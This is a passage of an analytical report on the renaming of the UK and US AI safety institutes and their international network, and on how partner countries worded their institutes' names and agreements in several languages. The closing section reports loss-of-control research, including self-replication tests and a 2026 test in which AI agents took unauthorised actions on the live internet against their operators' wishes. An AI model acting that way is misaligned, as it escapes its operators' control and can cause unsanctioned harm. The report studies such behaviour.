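"CAISI tested the model" could now refer to either body, and a reader who knew only the Canadian one would assume that the S still stood for safety. The risk was greatest in the network's own papers and meetings, where both might appear in the same list of participants. A search for the acronym would also return documents from both countries. Kim avoids the confusion in his slides by labelling the two "Canada AISI" and "USA CAISI". The Americans' later acronym, CAISSI, differs from the Canadian one by a single letter, so a typing error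 could still cause the same confusion.

### What the names alone convey

The new British name was vague in English, and a literal Chinese or German translation hid the change altogether. In contrast, the new US name, "Center for AI Standards and Innovation", makes both the loss of "safety" and the new emphasis on helping industry visible in any language. But it does not indicate that the centre tests models for their ability to assist with biological or chemical weapons.

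The American change could look larger in Chinese than in English, because *anquan* is the ordinary Chinese word for both "safety" and "security". An English speaker who sees that "safety" has gone may wonder whether "security" remains, but a Chinese reader sees the word for both disappear, even though most of Lutnick's list concerned *anquan* in the sense of security. The Korean compound in Yu's article poses a smaller problem because it joins "standards" and "innovation" without an "and", so a reader could think the centre's job is innovation in standards.

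Journalists have put "safety" back when describing the US centre. Yu's headline calls Paul Christiano, a researcher from the centre who was joining OpenAI's board, the US government's AI *anjeon* ("safety") chief. When the centre's director resigned in July 2026, ZDNet Korea's headline described the body as a safety evaluation agency. ABC News still called it "the US center for AI safety" that November, after the body had changed its name twice. A foreign official looking for a counterpart on biological weapons could guess the right British body from its name but might well overlook the American one.

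## The network refuses a new name in July 2025 and takes one in December

By the summer of 2025, the name "International Network of AI Safety Institutes" described fewer than half of the network's ten members. Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore had AI safety institutes. Britain and the United States had renamed theirs, and France and the European Commission had never used the term. An overview that Akiko Murakami, the head of the Japanese institute, presented that July included Australia and Kenya as participants but listed no institute for either.

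The members argued about the mismatch, and in December they settled on a name that contains neither "safety" nor "security". No other decision about the renamings involved all ten members, so the new name is the closest thing to a joint response from Britain's and America's partners, although Britain and the United States also took part in the decision.

### Vancouver, July 2025

The members met in Vancouver in July, for the third time since the network's launch. In an interview that MLex published on 24 July, Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of the South Korean institute, said they had discussed a proposal to rename the network following the British and American name changes, but had not approved it because some members were opposed. Neither the names of those members nor their reasons are public.

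The proposed name is not known either, and the meaning of the refusal depends on it. If the proposal was to replace "safety" with "security", the objectors may have been defending a broad agenda, or just the remits of their own institutes. South Korea's AI Basic Act, for example, leaves national security to other agencies. If the proposal was to drop both words, the objectors accepted five months later what they had first refused. Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore had an obvious motive to keep "safety", since it was in their own institutes' names, but there is no evidence that any of them objected.

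The only evidence for the refusal is Kim's account, as one journalist reported it. Kim was in a position to know, because the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists him among nine representatives in its photograph of the meeting. He also had little reason to invent a disagreement about the name, since his main message was that the members would keep working together on safety and security however far their national policies diverged.

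After both national renamings, Australian officials still described the network's purpose as safety in their account of the Vancouver meeting. They wrote that the members had met to advance AI "safety science". They also described the network as "catalysing" a new phase of cooperation on AI safety, a phrase from the mission statement that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had adopted in 2024.

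### Kim's account in October

Three months later, Kim said the leading institutes were shifting their work from theoretical threats posed by foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which developers build other systems) to security risks such as malicious use (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). He added that cooperation within the network remained strong despite the changes in American policy.

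Kim's contrast conflates the distinction between theoretical and demonstrated risks with the distinction between a system's own faults and its misuse. Some kinds of misuse are still largely hypothetical, such as an amateur building a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, while some faults, such as biased loan decisions, are already common. Howard Lutnick had made much the same division in June, when he counted biosecurity among the "demonstrable" risks. Loss of control is the subject most likely to be neglected when risks are sorted this way, though Kim did not name it.

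His own staff had recently done some of the work he was describing. From 25 to 28 August they joined two American national laboratories in Livermore, California, for a workshop on how people might abuse AI models to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The US State Department supported the workshop, and participants also practised red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Korea AISI's *미국 리버모어에서 열린 CBRN AI 안보 리스크 국제 협력 (8월말)* (2025), the institute's account of the workshop, uses *anbo*, national security, for the risks in its headline, but its text uses *anjeonseong*, a word for safety, for what the tests evaluate.

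Of the partner officials in this record, Kim came closest to confirming the view that the institutes' work had narrowed. In his October interview, he described a shift in what the institutes studied, not only in what they were called. But he was talking about the leading institutes in general, and he did not say that the network had agreed on the shift or that anyone had stopped work on other risks.

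### San Diego, December 2025

The members met again in the first week of December in San Diego, alongside NeurIPS, a major AI research conference, and agreed to rename the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex was the first to report the change. Its 8 December article, *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025), cited a draft document that attributed the new name to a "re-focus" of the group's priorities.

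The UK government's official account, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, is dated 9 December. It gives the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development as the reasons for the change, and explains that the science of measurement and evaluation has to keep up with the technology. It is hard to tell how much of a change this was. In the opening sentence, the members promise to "re-double their shared focus" on measurement, which suggests continuity, but a summary line just below uses the word "re-focus", which suggests a change of direction.

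The announcement's wording is more informative than its stated reasons. "Safety" appears only in the network's old name, "security" only in the British institute's name, and "risk" and "harm" not at all. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, talked about trust, progress and benefits, and the institute's interim director, Adam Beaumont, talked about "rigorous, practical ways of testing advanced AI". The government presented evaluation mainly as a way to win the public's trust and so speed up AI adoption. Nothing in the announcement indicates that the network's members tested models for dangerous abilities.

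Kim gave a similar explanation. In *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says*, Yoo (2025) reported that he said the new name was mainly meant to align the network's priorities with rapid changes in AI over the past year. Yoo does not report him connecting this with the move towards security risks that he had described in October. The connection would be natural, but the new name refers to measurement, not security.

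Yoo also writes that the change followed "UK-led calls" to abandon the old label. This is the only published indication of who pressed for a new name, and it is unclear whether the phrase is Kim's or Yoo's. Kim said in the same interview that his institute was preparing a "national AI safety ecosystem master plan", so he evidently did not object to using the word "safety" domestically.

MLex emphasized the loss of "safety" in both the report by Hersey and Yoo and a note on the official statement, headlined *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). Hersey and Yoo called the network the "latest" to drop the word, linking its decision to the British and American ones. The British government had not made that connection. The British and American changes did come first, and Kim had already linked the July proposal to them.

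Other outlets followed the official emphasis. The British technology news site UKTN ran *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025), a headline that could mislead a hurried reader into thinking that the individual institutes had changed their names. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, went further than the government had. Its *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* contrasts the new emphasis on evaluation with "a narrower focus on institutional safety frameworks", which presents the loss of "safety" as a broadening. The official text does not support this. It never describes the earlier agenda as narrow, and the network had been running joint tests since its launch, so it had never dealt only with institutional frameworks.

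The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and the network's new name contains neither word. MLex's headline would therefore have stayed accurate in a literal Chinese translation, unlike Fortune's headline about the British change.

### From chair to coordinator

The December announcement also settled who led the network, which had been uncertain for much of the year. Murakami's slides in July listed the United States as chair and Britain as the secretariat, so Britain was already doing the network's administrative work when members rejected the new name in Vancouver. Britain became "Network Coordinator" in December, and there has been no mention of a chair since.

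Britain probably had more influence than the title "coordinator" suggests. The British government defined the role as helping to shape work on rigorous measurement, and Beaumont spoke of "supporting partners". Nothing published gives the coordinator power to set the agenda or decide the name. But Britain had reportedly led the calls for a new name, and it became coordinator at the same meeting that adopted one.

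American officials described the arrangement differently. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), published in February, mentions Britain only in the list of members. It credits the US centre with hosting the San Diego meeting, which Kim had expected Britain to co-host, and with founding the network in November 2024. The article uses the centre's new name even when describing 2024, before the renaming, and omits the old names of both the centre and the network, which included "safety".

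The US and British governments described the network in nearly the same words but treated its past differently. NIST wrote that the network "focuses on strengthening the science that underpins AI evaluation", which reads as though evaluation had always been its subject. UK AISI, in a post on the network's February paper, wrote that the network "has re-focused its work" on that science, and gave the former name.

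### The name in Japanese

Japan AISI's *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), a report from the end of March, is the best record of how a member handled the new name in its own language. It says that the San Diego meeting agreed on the new name, which it gives in English without a Japanese translation or an explanation. Everywhere else it calls the network *AISI kokusai nettowaku*, "AISI international network", as the institute had before.

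The English edition, Japan AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), uses the network's new name more often than the Japanese original does. The original uses the old Japanese short name nine times. The translators rendered it as the new name in six of those places and as the old name in three, two of which concern events before December 2025. The name change is therefore much more visible to foreign readers than to Japanese readers. The translators ask readers to consult the Japanese text for accuracy, so the version with the older usage is authoritative.

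Japan AISI more likely kept the old short form for convenience than in protest. The short form is much shorter than the new English name, and it contains no Japanese word for safety, only the initials AISI, which still suited the British institute. The Japanese staff also used those initials for the US centre, which the English edition calls "the U.S. AISI (CAISI)". Japan AISI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026) still used the short form in July 2026, on a slide that correctly gives Britain's new role as *kodineta*, "coordinator", so the institute had kept up with the network's affairs and preferred the old label.

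Japanese officials used both "safety" and "security" to describe the partner bodies. A notice for an international forum in January 2026, Japan AISI's *Hiroshima Global Forum for Trustworthy AI 開催のお知らせ*, refers to each country's body for AI *anzensei/sekyuriti*, and the English text below it has "AI safety and security agencies". This was a practical solution for a host whose guests no longer shared a label, and the network could also have used both words if its members had wanted to.

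British and Japanese officials could use different names for the network without practical trouble. The British, Japanese and American accounts of its purpose differed more than the names did.

| Source | What the network is for | Where "safety" appears in connection with the network |
|---|---|---|
| UK government, December 2025 | Measuring and evaluating what advanced AI can do, which helps people to trust and adopt it | Only in the old name |
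| NIST, February 2026 | Strengthening the science of evaluation; the US centre takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence" | Nowhere |
| Japan AISI, March 2026 | International cooperation on the technical side of AI safety | In the description of the purpose and in the old name |

### Compromise, translation or retreat

The new name describes a method. The members measure and evaluate, and they hope to do both scientifically. They may have chosen the name as a compromise, because it would translate without ambiguity, or because they no longer wished to state a common purpose.

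Some documents suggest that the new name was a compromise. Kim reported opposition in July, Yoo reported British pressure for a change, and the Japanese institute recorded an agreement in December. But no official has called the name a compromise, and it is not obviously a midpoint. The word "measurement" was no concession for the Americans, because the US centre's parent body, NIST, is the national measurement institute and wrote in February of promoting "gold-standard measurement science". Britain had already removed "safety" from its own institute's name. The members who objected in July gained, at most, the absence of "security". Judging by the institutes' remits, this may have mattered to them, since a network for "AI security" would have been a poor fit for the private-sector focus of an institute like Kim's.

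The new name avoids the problem that German *Sicherheit* and Chinese *anquan* can each mean safety or security. Its three nouns translate as *Messung*, *Bewertung* and *Wissenschaft* in German, and as *celiang*, *pinggu* and *kexue* in Chinese. No document suggests that the members chose the name with translation in mind. The Japanese institute made little use of this advantage, since it left the name in English, and Japanese and Korean can already distinguish safety from security. The European Commission, which publishes in 24 languages, had more to gain, but there is no sign that it asked for the change.

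The new name also poses difficulties for translators. The British announcement makes clear that "Advanced AI measurement" means the measurement of advanced AI, but the phrase alone could also mean advanced ways of measuring AI, or measurement using AI. German and Chinese translators would have to choose one meaning. The Japanese report omits the "and" before "Science" and prints "Measurement, Evaluation Science", which turns two subjects into one. These problems are small compared with those caused by a word that covers both accidents and attacks, and they don't affect which risks the network seems to include.

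The texts best support reading the change as a retreat from stating a purpose, at least as a description of what happened. At the launch in 2024, NIST called the network an effort to "advance the science of AI safety", and the mission statement made cooperation on AI safety its aim. The Korean institute's slides of spring 2025 gave the goal as a common scientific understanding of AI safety risks and of how to respond to them (Korea AISI used the word *anjeon*). The December announcement still mentioned the science but no longer gave its purpose. A network for measurement can test how well a model designs a pathogen or writes software for a bank.

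The network retreated less than its change of name suggests, because its mission statement had not named any particular harm either. The new name covers two of the network's four priorities, research and testing, fairly well. It leaves out inclusion, the promise to help countries with fewer resources take part, although Kenya remained a member. The network did not hide its former name. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published in July after a meeting in Seoul, still gave that name beside the new abbreviation, NAAIMES.

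No official has said that the retreat was intentional. The most plausible account is that the new name was both a retreat and a compromise. Members that disagreed about "safety" could all accept a description of their tests, and each could give its own reason for running them, as the British, American and Japanese documents do. On this account, members left the purpose out of the name to reach agreement, and some of the July objectors may have accepted the omission to keep the tests going. The published record is consistent with this but does not prove it, because the wording of the July proposal and the discussion in San Diego are both unknown.

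Under the new name, members can study bias, loss of control or misuse as part of evaluation, but they don't have to study any of them. A government that thought the network was neglecting accidents could previously have cited the network's name. It would now have to cite the 2024 mission statement, if the other members still regard that as binding.

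## What partner countries called their own institutes and agreements afterwards

While the network was dropping "safety" from its name, several members kept the word in their own institutes' names, and Australia chose it for a new institute. The table lists the names four members were using in 2026.

| Country | Name in the national language | English name | Latest use | Change after February 2025 |
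|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | *Institut canadien de la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (ICSIA) in French | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (CAISI) | October 2026 | None |
| South Korea | AI안전연구소 (*AI anjeon yeonguso*) | Korea AI Safety Institute | July 2026 in English, November 2026 in Korean | None |
| Japan | AIセーフティ・インスティテュート (*AI sefuti insutityuto*) | Japan AI Safety Institute | July 2026 | None |
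| Australia | English only | Australian AI Safety Institute | May 2026 | New institute |

The table leaves out Singapore, which also had a safety institute, as well as India and Kenya, so the pattern may not hold for them. Two other members, the European Commission's AI Office and France's INESIA, had no "safety" label to keep, since the AI Office has neither "safety" nor "security" in its English name and INESIA has had "Security" in its English name since January 2025.

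### Australia's new institute

Australia's choice of name is better evidence than a name another government kept, because Australia had no existing staff, acronym or letterhead to preserve. In July 2025, after both national renamings, the head of the Japanese institute still listed no institute for Australia. By March 2026 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources was promising to establish "our AI safety institute" in the first half of the year. The government knew that the network had dropped "safety" from its name, because the department used the new name in the same announcement. On 25 May the institute was still being set up.

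Australian officials gave no reason for the name. The closest they came was to say that the National AI Plan aims to keep Australians safe, partly through international cooperation on "AI risks and safety". That explains why the government wanted an institute, but it would apply equally to one with "Security" in its name. The choice does show that an ally of Britain and the United States could still use the word "safety" in 2026 without apparent difficulty.

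### Why the others may have kept theirs

Canada has come closest to giving a reason for keeping its institute's name. In September 2025, seven months after Peter Kyle's announcement, officials prepared a note to help Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, answer questions in Parliament about why the government had created the institute. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) suggested the answer that "ensuring safety is critical to building public trust in AI systems". The government was therefore still comfortable defending the institute in terms of safety, but the answer explains why it founded the institute in 2024, not why it kept the name.

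Funding may have helped to preserve the name. The Canadian government had promised C$50 million for "AI safety" in April 2024, before the institute existed. In June 2026 it promised another C$50 million to expand the institute, according to Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures*. Ministers could easily have renamed the institute then but did not, either because they chose to keep "safety" or because nobody raised the question.

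Inertia also seems to have kept some old names in use. The Canadian institute's web page, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, still calls the network the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, even though staff added a blog post to the page dated 8 July 2026, seven months after the network changed its name. It would be wrong to read the old name there as a protest, and the same caution applies to the institute keeping its own name.

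In South Korea, the AI Basic Act is a likelier explanation for keeping *anjeon* (safety) in the institute's name. Changing it to *anbo* (security) would have suggested national security duties, which the act leaves to other agencies. However, no Korean official has said that the act was the reason. The director's field does not explain the name. Korea AISI's *AISI Leadership* describes Kim Myuhng-joo as a security expert, and since 2019 he has led a research centre with "Security" in its title.

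The Koreans' work under this name covers both faults and misuse. At an event in Seoul on 15 May 2026, Kim announced a Korean edition of the second International AI Safety Report, with 26 examples from Korean companies, universities and public bodies. *'2026 International AI Safety Report' Presentation and Discussion Event Held* (2026), from the Korean research institute KDI, lists misuse, technical safeguards and hallucination (a model presenting something false as fact) among the examples' subjects. The British embassy hosted the event, and the British institute organised it with KDI. Each institute appeared under its own name, and British officials evidently had no objection to a discussion of "AI safety".

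### Names that would survive a change in English

If Canada followed Britain and replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's English name, the acronyms in both languages would stay the same. So would the French name, because *sécurité* can mean either.

One English version of the Canadian institute's founding announcement had already changed "Safety" to "Security" by accident. The minister responsible, François-Philippe Champagne, launched the institute in Montreal on 12 November 2024. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) uses the official name in its title. But Brooks (2024), writing for CIFAR, the research organisation that runs part of the institute's programme, quotes Champagne praising "the Canadian Institute for Artificial Intelligence Security" in *Government of Canada announces Canadian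 AI Safety Institute*. The headline and the rest of the article use "Safety".

In Brooks's French version, Champagne uses the institute's official French name, which contains *sécurité*. Most likely he or his staff wrote the quotation in French, and a translator rendered *sécurité* as "security" without checking the official English name. The translation made it appear that a Canadian minister had launched a security institute three months before the British renaming, but nobody seems to have taken the wording as a statement of policy.

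The French text also uses the adjective *sécuritaire* for both "safe" and "secure". It uses the word where the president of Canada's National Research Council spoke of "safe and reliable" development, and where the head of an AI institute in Edmonton spoke of "secure AI adoption". However, it translates Champagne's "safe" as *sûre*.

The single French word covered a broad remit. Brooks reported that the National Research Council would work on cybersecurity and national security, while CIFAR's programme would cover subjects such as disinformation, health care and privacy. The launch release from Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada, the same department under its French name, gave disinformation campaigns, cybersecurity breaches and election interference as examples of risk, all of them deliberate. By 2026 the institute's page listed fraud and impersonation as well as systems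 that hinder human oversight. Canada had put much of what Britain now calls security under "safety", as Britain had done in 2023.

The English name of China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, contains "Safety", but the Chinese word *anquan* can also be translated as "Security". The English name could therefore change while the Chinese name stayed the same, so "Safety" does not show a decision to side with Canada or Japan against Britain.

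If Korea or Japan changed "safety" to "security" only in its institute's English name, that name would no longer match the one in its own language. The Korean institute would have to choose between *anbo* (national security) and *boan* (the protection of systems). The Japanese institute's name is the English words "safety institute" in Japanese script, with the loanword *sefuti* in place of the native *anzen*. It would have to use *sekyuriti* instead, which would make the change as visible in Japanese as in English.

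### Agreements between the institutes

Governments can keep an institute's name for years without thinking about it, but they have to choose a title for each new agreement. Four agreements from 2026 involve at least one institute that still had "Safety" in its name.

| Date | Parties | Word in the title or headline |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | Australia and Canada | "Safety" |
| 25 May | Australia and Britain | "Safety and security" in Australia, "security" in Britain |
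| 8 July | Canada and South Korea | "Safety" |
| 13 October | Canada and Britain | "Security" in both countries |

Among the four agreements, "security" appears only where Britain was a party. Four is too few to establish a rule, but Canada used both "safety" and "security" within about three months, so its choice of word seems to have depended more on the partner than on a settled Canadian view.

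In March the Australian and Canadian governments agreed to exchange information and do joint research on reducing the risks of advanced AI. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) describes the agreement as cooperation between two safety institutes. The Canadian and Korean institutes signed a similar agreement in July, and Canada NewsWire's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding to advance AI* (2026) describes it as a commitment to a "robust and responsible global approach to AI safety".

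Australia and Britain described their agreement with different emphases. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) uses both "safety" and "security" in its title, matching the names of the two institutes. The UK Government's press release, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, has only "security" in its headline. Its text uses both words in the opposite order, "AI security and safety", and connects the agreement with the rapid growth of AI's cybersecurity abilities.

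The two governments described much the same work, including sharing information about what advanced models can do and good ways of testing them. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources also listed support for the network, under its new name. Australia presented the pact as one on safety and security, and Britain presented it as one on security, although neither limited the listed work to attacks or crime.

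British officials also applied "security" to other governments' work. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that in April Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle as technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. It also refers to a July meeting of "AI Security Institutes". The network had never had that name, and several members still called themselves safety institutes, so the phrase may have been a reporter's shorthand.

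Germany, which belongs to the network only through the European Union, offers a weaker example. In February, Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister, welcomed cooperation with Canada on "AI security, compute capacity, and innovation" (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). In German he would probably have said *Sicherheit*, which can also be translated as "safety". He was also talking about cooperation between governments, so the remark is not evidence that Germany was planning an institute with either word in its name.

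### The partnership of 13 October 2026

Canada and Britain announced during Solomon's visit to London that they were renewing their partnership on "AI security". The partnership recommitted the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute to working together, and built on a May 2024 agreement called the UK-Canada Science of AI Safety Partnership. The partnership's title had changed from "safety" to "security", although the Canadian institute still had "safety" in its name.

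Each government published the announcement on its own website, as the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). The English texts are almost identical, apart from the headlines and a Canadian introduction about Solomon's visit. The Canadian version has the British spellings "organisations" and "prioritise", which Canadian officials normally spell with a *z*. This suggests that someone in London drafted the shared text. If so, "AI security" was probably a British phrase that Canada accepted, though Canadian officials also put it in their own headline.

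The shared text uses "security" ten times and "safety" three times. Two of the uses of "safety" are in the names of the Canadian institute and the 2024 partnership. The third describes a meeting of ministers that Solomon had convened in September to strengthen cooperation on "AI safety". The text presents that meeting as one of several recent actions to advance "global AI security", so it treats work on safety as a contribution to security. It defines neither word.

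The governments listed three areas of joint work:

- They would develop compatible standards for AI security, so that each country could recognise good practice in the other, and identify priorities for international standards.
- They would share more information, including sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, and exchange lessons on domestic resilience.
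- They would hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and methods of evaluation, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests.

The standards and the Five Eyes channels fit the new title well, though it is unclear from the text which sense of "AI security" the standards would cover. The technical exchanges would fit either title. Researchers could use them to compare tests of whether a model helps with cyberattacks or tests of whether it deceives its operators, since "emerging risks" covers both. The only specific risk the text mentions is cyber risk from AI, and it omits bias, weapons and loss of control.

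In the 2024 agreement, the governments had also promised shared expertise, joint research priorities and staff exchanges. Britain promised in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK on advancing artificial intelligence* to share some of its institute's priority access to a national computing resource for joint research. In the 2026 announcement, the governments do not mention computing and say only that they will explore staff exchanges. They add standards and intelligence channels, which make the partnership look more like ordinary cooperation between security allies. But the announcement is short and not a full account of the work, and the governments described the new agreement as "deepening" the old one.

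Judging by the French version's web address, its headline refers to a partnership *en matière de sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle*. The Canadian institute's French name also ends in *sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle*, so a French-speaking Canadian would have no reason to ask why a safety institute was doing security work. If a translator also used *sécurité* for the British institute, the two institutes would appear to work on the same subject.

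Solomon had not given up the English word "safety". Three weeks before the London visit, he was discussing a new international organisation with other G7 governments, and The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reported that its purpose would be to tackle AI safety. The next day, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety* (Karadeglija, 2026) quoted him as saying that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" on the subject. L'Écho de Laval's headline on the same remarks, *Le Canada travaille avec des partenaires sur la sécurité de l'IA* (2026), used "sécurité", the word that would soon describe the partnership with Britain. Because the French word stayed the same, only people following Canadian policy in English could have thought that Solomon changed his emphasis between September and October.

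A month later French officials had to translate in the other direction. On 9 November France published a declaration on advanced AI, which Canada also signed. The French title, *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (Élysée, 2026), has only *sécurité*, but the English title, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), has both "safety" and "security". The opening sentence distinguishes the two ideas in both languages, with *sûre, sécurisée* in French and "safe, secure" in English, so the translator had some reason to think that the one French noun in the title stood for both English ones.

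*Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) shows that the signatories wanted common methods for evaluating both dangerous misuse and loss of control. Within two years, the French phrase *sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* had corresponded to "safety" in the name of Canada's institute, "security" in its partnership with Britain, and "safety and security" in the declaration.

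## Whether the shared work became narrower

An institute's name is weak evidence of what its staff do. Published research, grants and tests are better evidence, but they are incomplete because the British institute keeps some of its methods and aims secret. "Narrower" can mean that an institute studies fewer risks, consults fewer groups of people, or has less political commitment behind it. An institute can become narrower in one of these senses and broader in another, as when a government gives it more money but takes away one of its subjects.

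### The British institute's research before and after

The British institute's blog has 97 posts from February 2024 to October 2026, 25 from before the renaming and 72 from after it. The table gives examples by subject.

| Subject | Before 14 February 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | Tests of leading models (May 2024) | Tests involving biological AI tools (October 2026) |
| Cyber | Tests of leading models (May 2024) | Tests of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 (2026) |
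| Other crime | None | AI-generated child abuse images (December 2025), fraud (2026) |
| Loss of control | Plans for work on loss of control and autonomy (August 2024) | Self-replication (2025), sabotage of safety research (2026), unsanctioned actions by AI agents (2026) |
| Societal effects | Study of human-like AI (September 2024), call for grant applications (October 2024) | Grants (April 2025), voters (September 2025), persuasion (December 2025), productivity at work (February 2026) |
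| Bias | None | None |

Cyber research became more prominent, but not straight after the renaming. The ten posts with "cyber" in their titles (counting "cybercrime") all date from 2026. If the new name had caused the shift, some of them should have appeared in 2025.

A likelier cause is that the models became much better at hacking. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, compared with just over 10% in early 2024. The length of task they could finish unaided was doubling about every eight months. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the institute had cut that estimate to under five months by February 2026. Titles are a crude measure of effort, and the institute had been testing cyber abilities since at least May 2024.

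Crime was the clearest addition in the February 2025 announcement. AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, describes an early test in which staff and government partners wrote requests for technical help with crimes such as embezzlement, reworded them to make a large dataset, and gave them to a range of models. Another model then graded each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. The test used only text and single questions, so it could not show whether a criminal would get more help over a long conversation.

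The agenda had six areas of risk. Three were kinds of misuse: cyberattacks, dangerous uses of science, and crime. The other three were autonomous systems, human influence and societal resilience. The institute described societal resilience as a new activity for 2025. Its staff planned to study people's overreliance on AI, changes in the labour market, and harm to health from unreliable outputs under this heading. They also listed market instability caused by interacting AI agents and risks from building AI into critical infrastructure.

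On the day of Peter Kyle's speech, the Center for AI Policy warned that the institute would neglect malfunctions in power grids and financial markets. Within three months, the institute had put both on its agenda. This was only planned work, but it showed that the warning was wrong about the institute's stated priorities.

The agenda is less clear about how the institute chooses its subjects. In one passage, staff favour risks that could cause severe and widespread harm "or" threaten national security. In another, they favour risks that could do both. The difference matters for a subject like the labour market, where the harm might be widespread but would be hard to describe as a threat to national security. A future minister who wanted a smaller programme could use the stricter wording without renaming the institute again.

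### Societal effects without bias

Several of the institute's later studies don't involve an attacker. A February 2026 study measured how much AI increased workers' productivity. In April the institute published research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In June it released RealityTest, a set of text and speech tests in five languages that measure whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* also covers emotional effects, and found that over a third of people in Britain had used AI for emotional support or social interaction.

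AISI listed societal impacts among its "security-critical domains", which stretches "security" about as far as the government had stretched "safety" in 2023. The listing shows that the word did little to restrict the researchers.

The evidence from grants is more mixed. In October 2024, AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* invited proposals on the broader societal risks of AI, beyond what individual models can do. Seven weeks after the renaming, AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 awards of up to £200,000 each. More than 300 teams had applied. The winners planned to develop training on AI risks for union members, study disinformation during security incidents, examine the use of AI in judicial decisions, and find ways to stop models working out where a photograph was taken.

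The institute made the final selection itself, so these awards show that it had not dropped privacy or disinformation, although some critics had inferred from the new name that it had. But it had designed the programme before the renaming. Its next programme, the Challenge Fund, opened on 5 March 2025 and emphasised security more obviously. AISI's *Grants* lists cyberattacks and misuse as examples of research topics the fund would support, and describes the fund's focus as four "AI security challenges". Applicants could still propose other work on safe AI, including on failures in healthcare or energy.

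No title or summary in the institute's list of posts mentions bias, either before or after February 2025. Bias is not among the six areas in the research agenda, and none of the 20 grant titles names it, although the institute had invited proposals on AI that reinforces social biases. This supports Ayesha Bhatti's view that the institute was never likely to do much on the subject. The exclusion of bias withdrew a promise and perhaps ended some unpublished work, but it did not end any visible programme.

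Researchers could still study some unequal effects under other headings. In one planned experiment, people would play a game in which a chatbot might deceive them, and AISI wanted to find out whether particular groups were easier to deceive. But the experiment would not show whether a model recommends higher interest rates to those groups. In 2023, the UK government had given both biased advice and chatbots that encourage harmful actions as examples of societal harm. The later work on influence is closer to the harmful encouragement than to the biased advice.

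### More work on loss of control

The claim that the shared work became narrower is weakest on loss of control. Kyle kept it among the institute's concerns in February 2025, and in May the institute made autonomous systems one of its six areas. It wanted to know whether models could get round developers' controls and whether they tended to try.

Staff mapped these risks with methods from nuclear power and aviation, including fault tree analysis, in which an engineer starts from an accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Safety engineers have used such methods for decades, so the institute was doing traditional safety work even with "Security" in its name.

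The *Frontier AI Trends Report* featured the results prominently. Between 2023 and 2025, models' success rate on simplified tests of the skills they would need to copy themselves rose from 5% to 60%. AISI found no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously.

The funding suggests the same conclusion. AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes an international fund, launched in 2025, for research on making AI systems act as people intend. The fund awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, while the 20 societal grants could have cost £4 million at most. Companies and charities also contributed to the alignment fund, so these sums do not show how the British government alone divided its spending. The institute also said that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. Still, alignment, which is what many AI researchers mean by "safety", received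 far more money after the institute dropped that word from its name.

In 2026, AI agents in one of the institute's own security tests took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The test was meant to measure a hacking ability that a criminal might use, but it became a case of loss of control when the system acted against its operators' wishes. The institute then investigated why the model had behaved this way and ran simulations to see how often another company's model would do something similar. If the institute had given up work on loss of control, it would have had to ignore the test's most important result.

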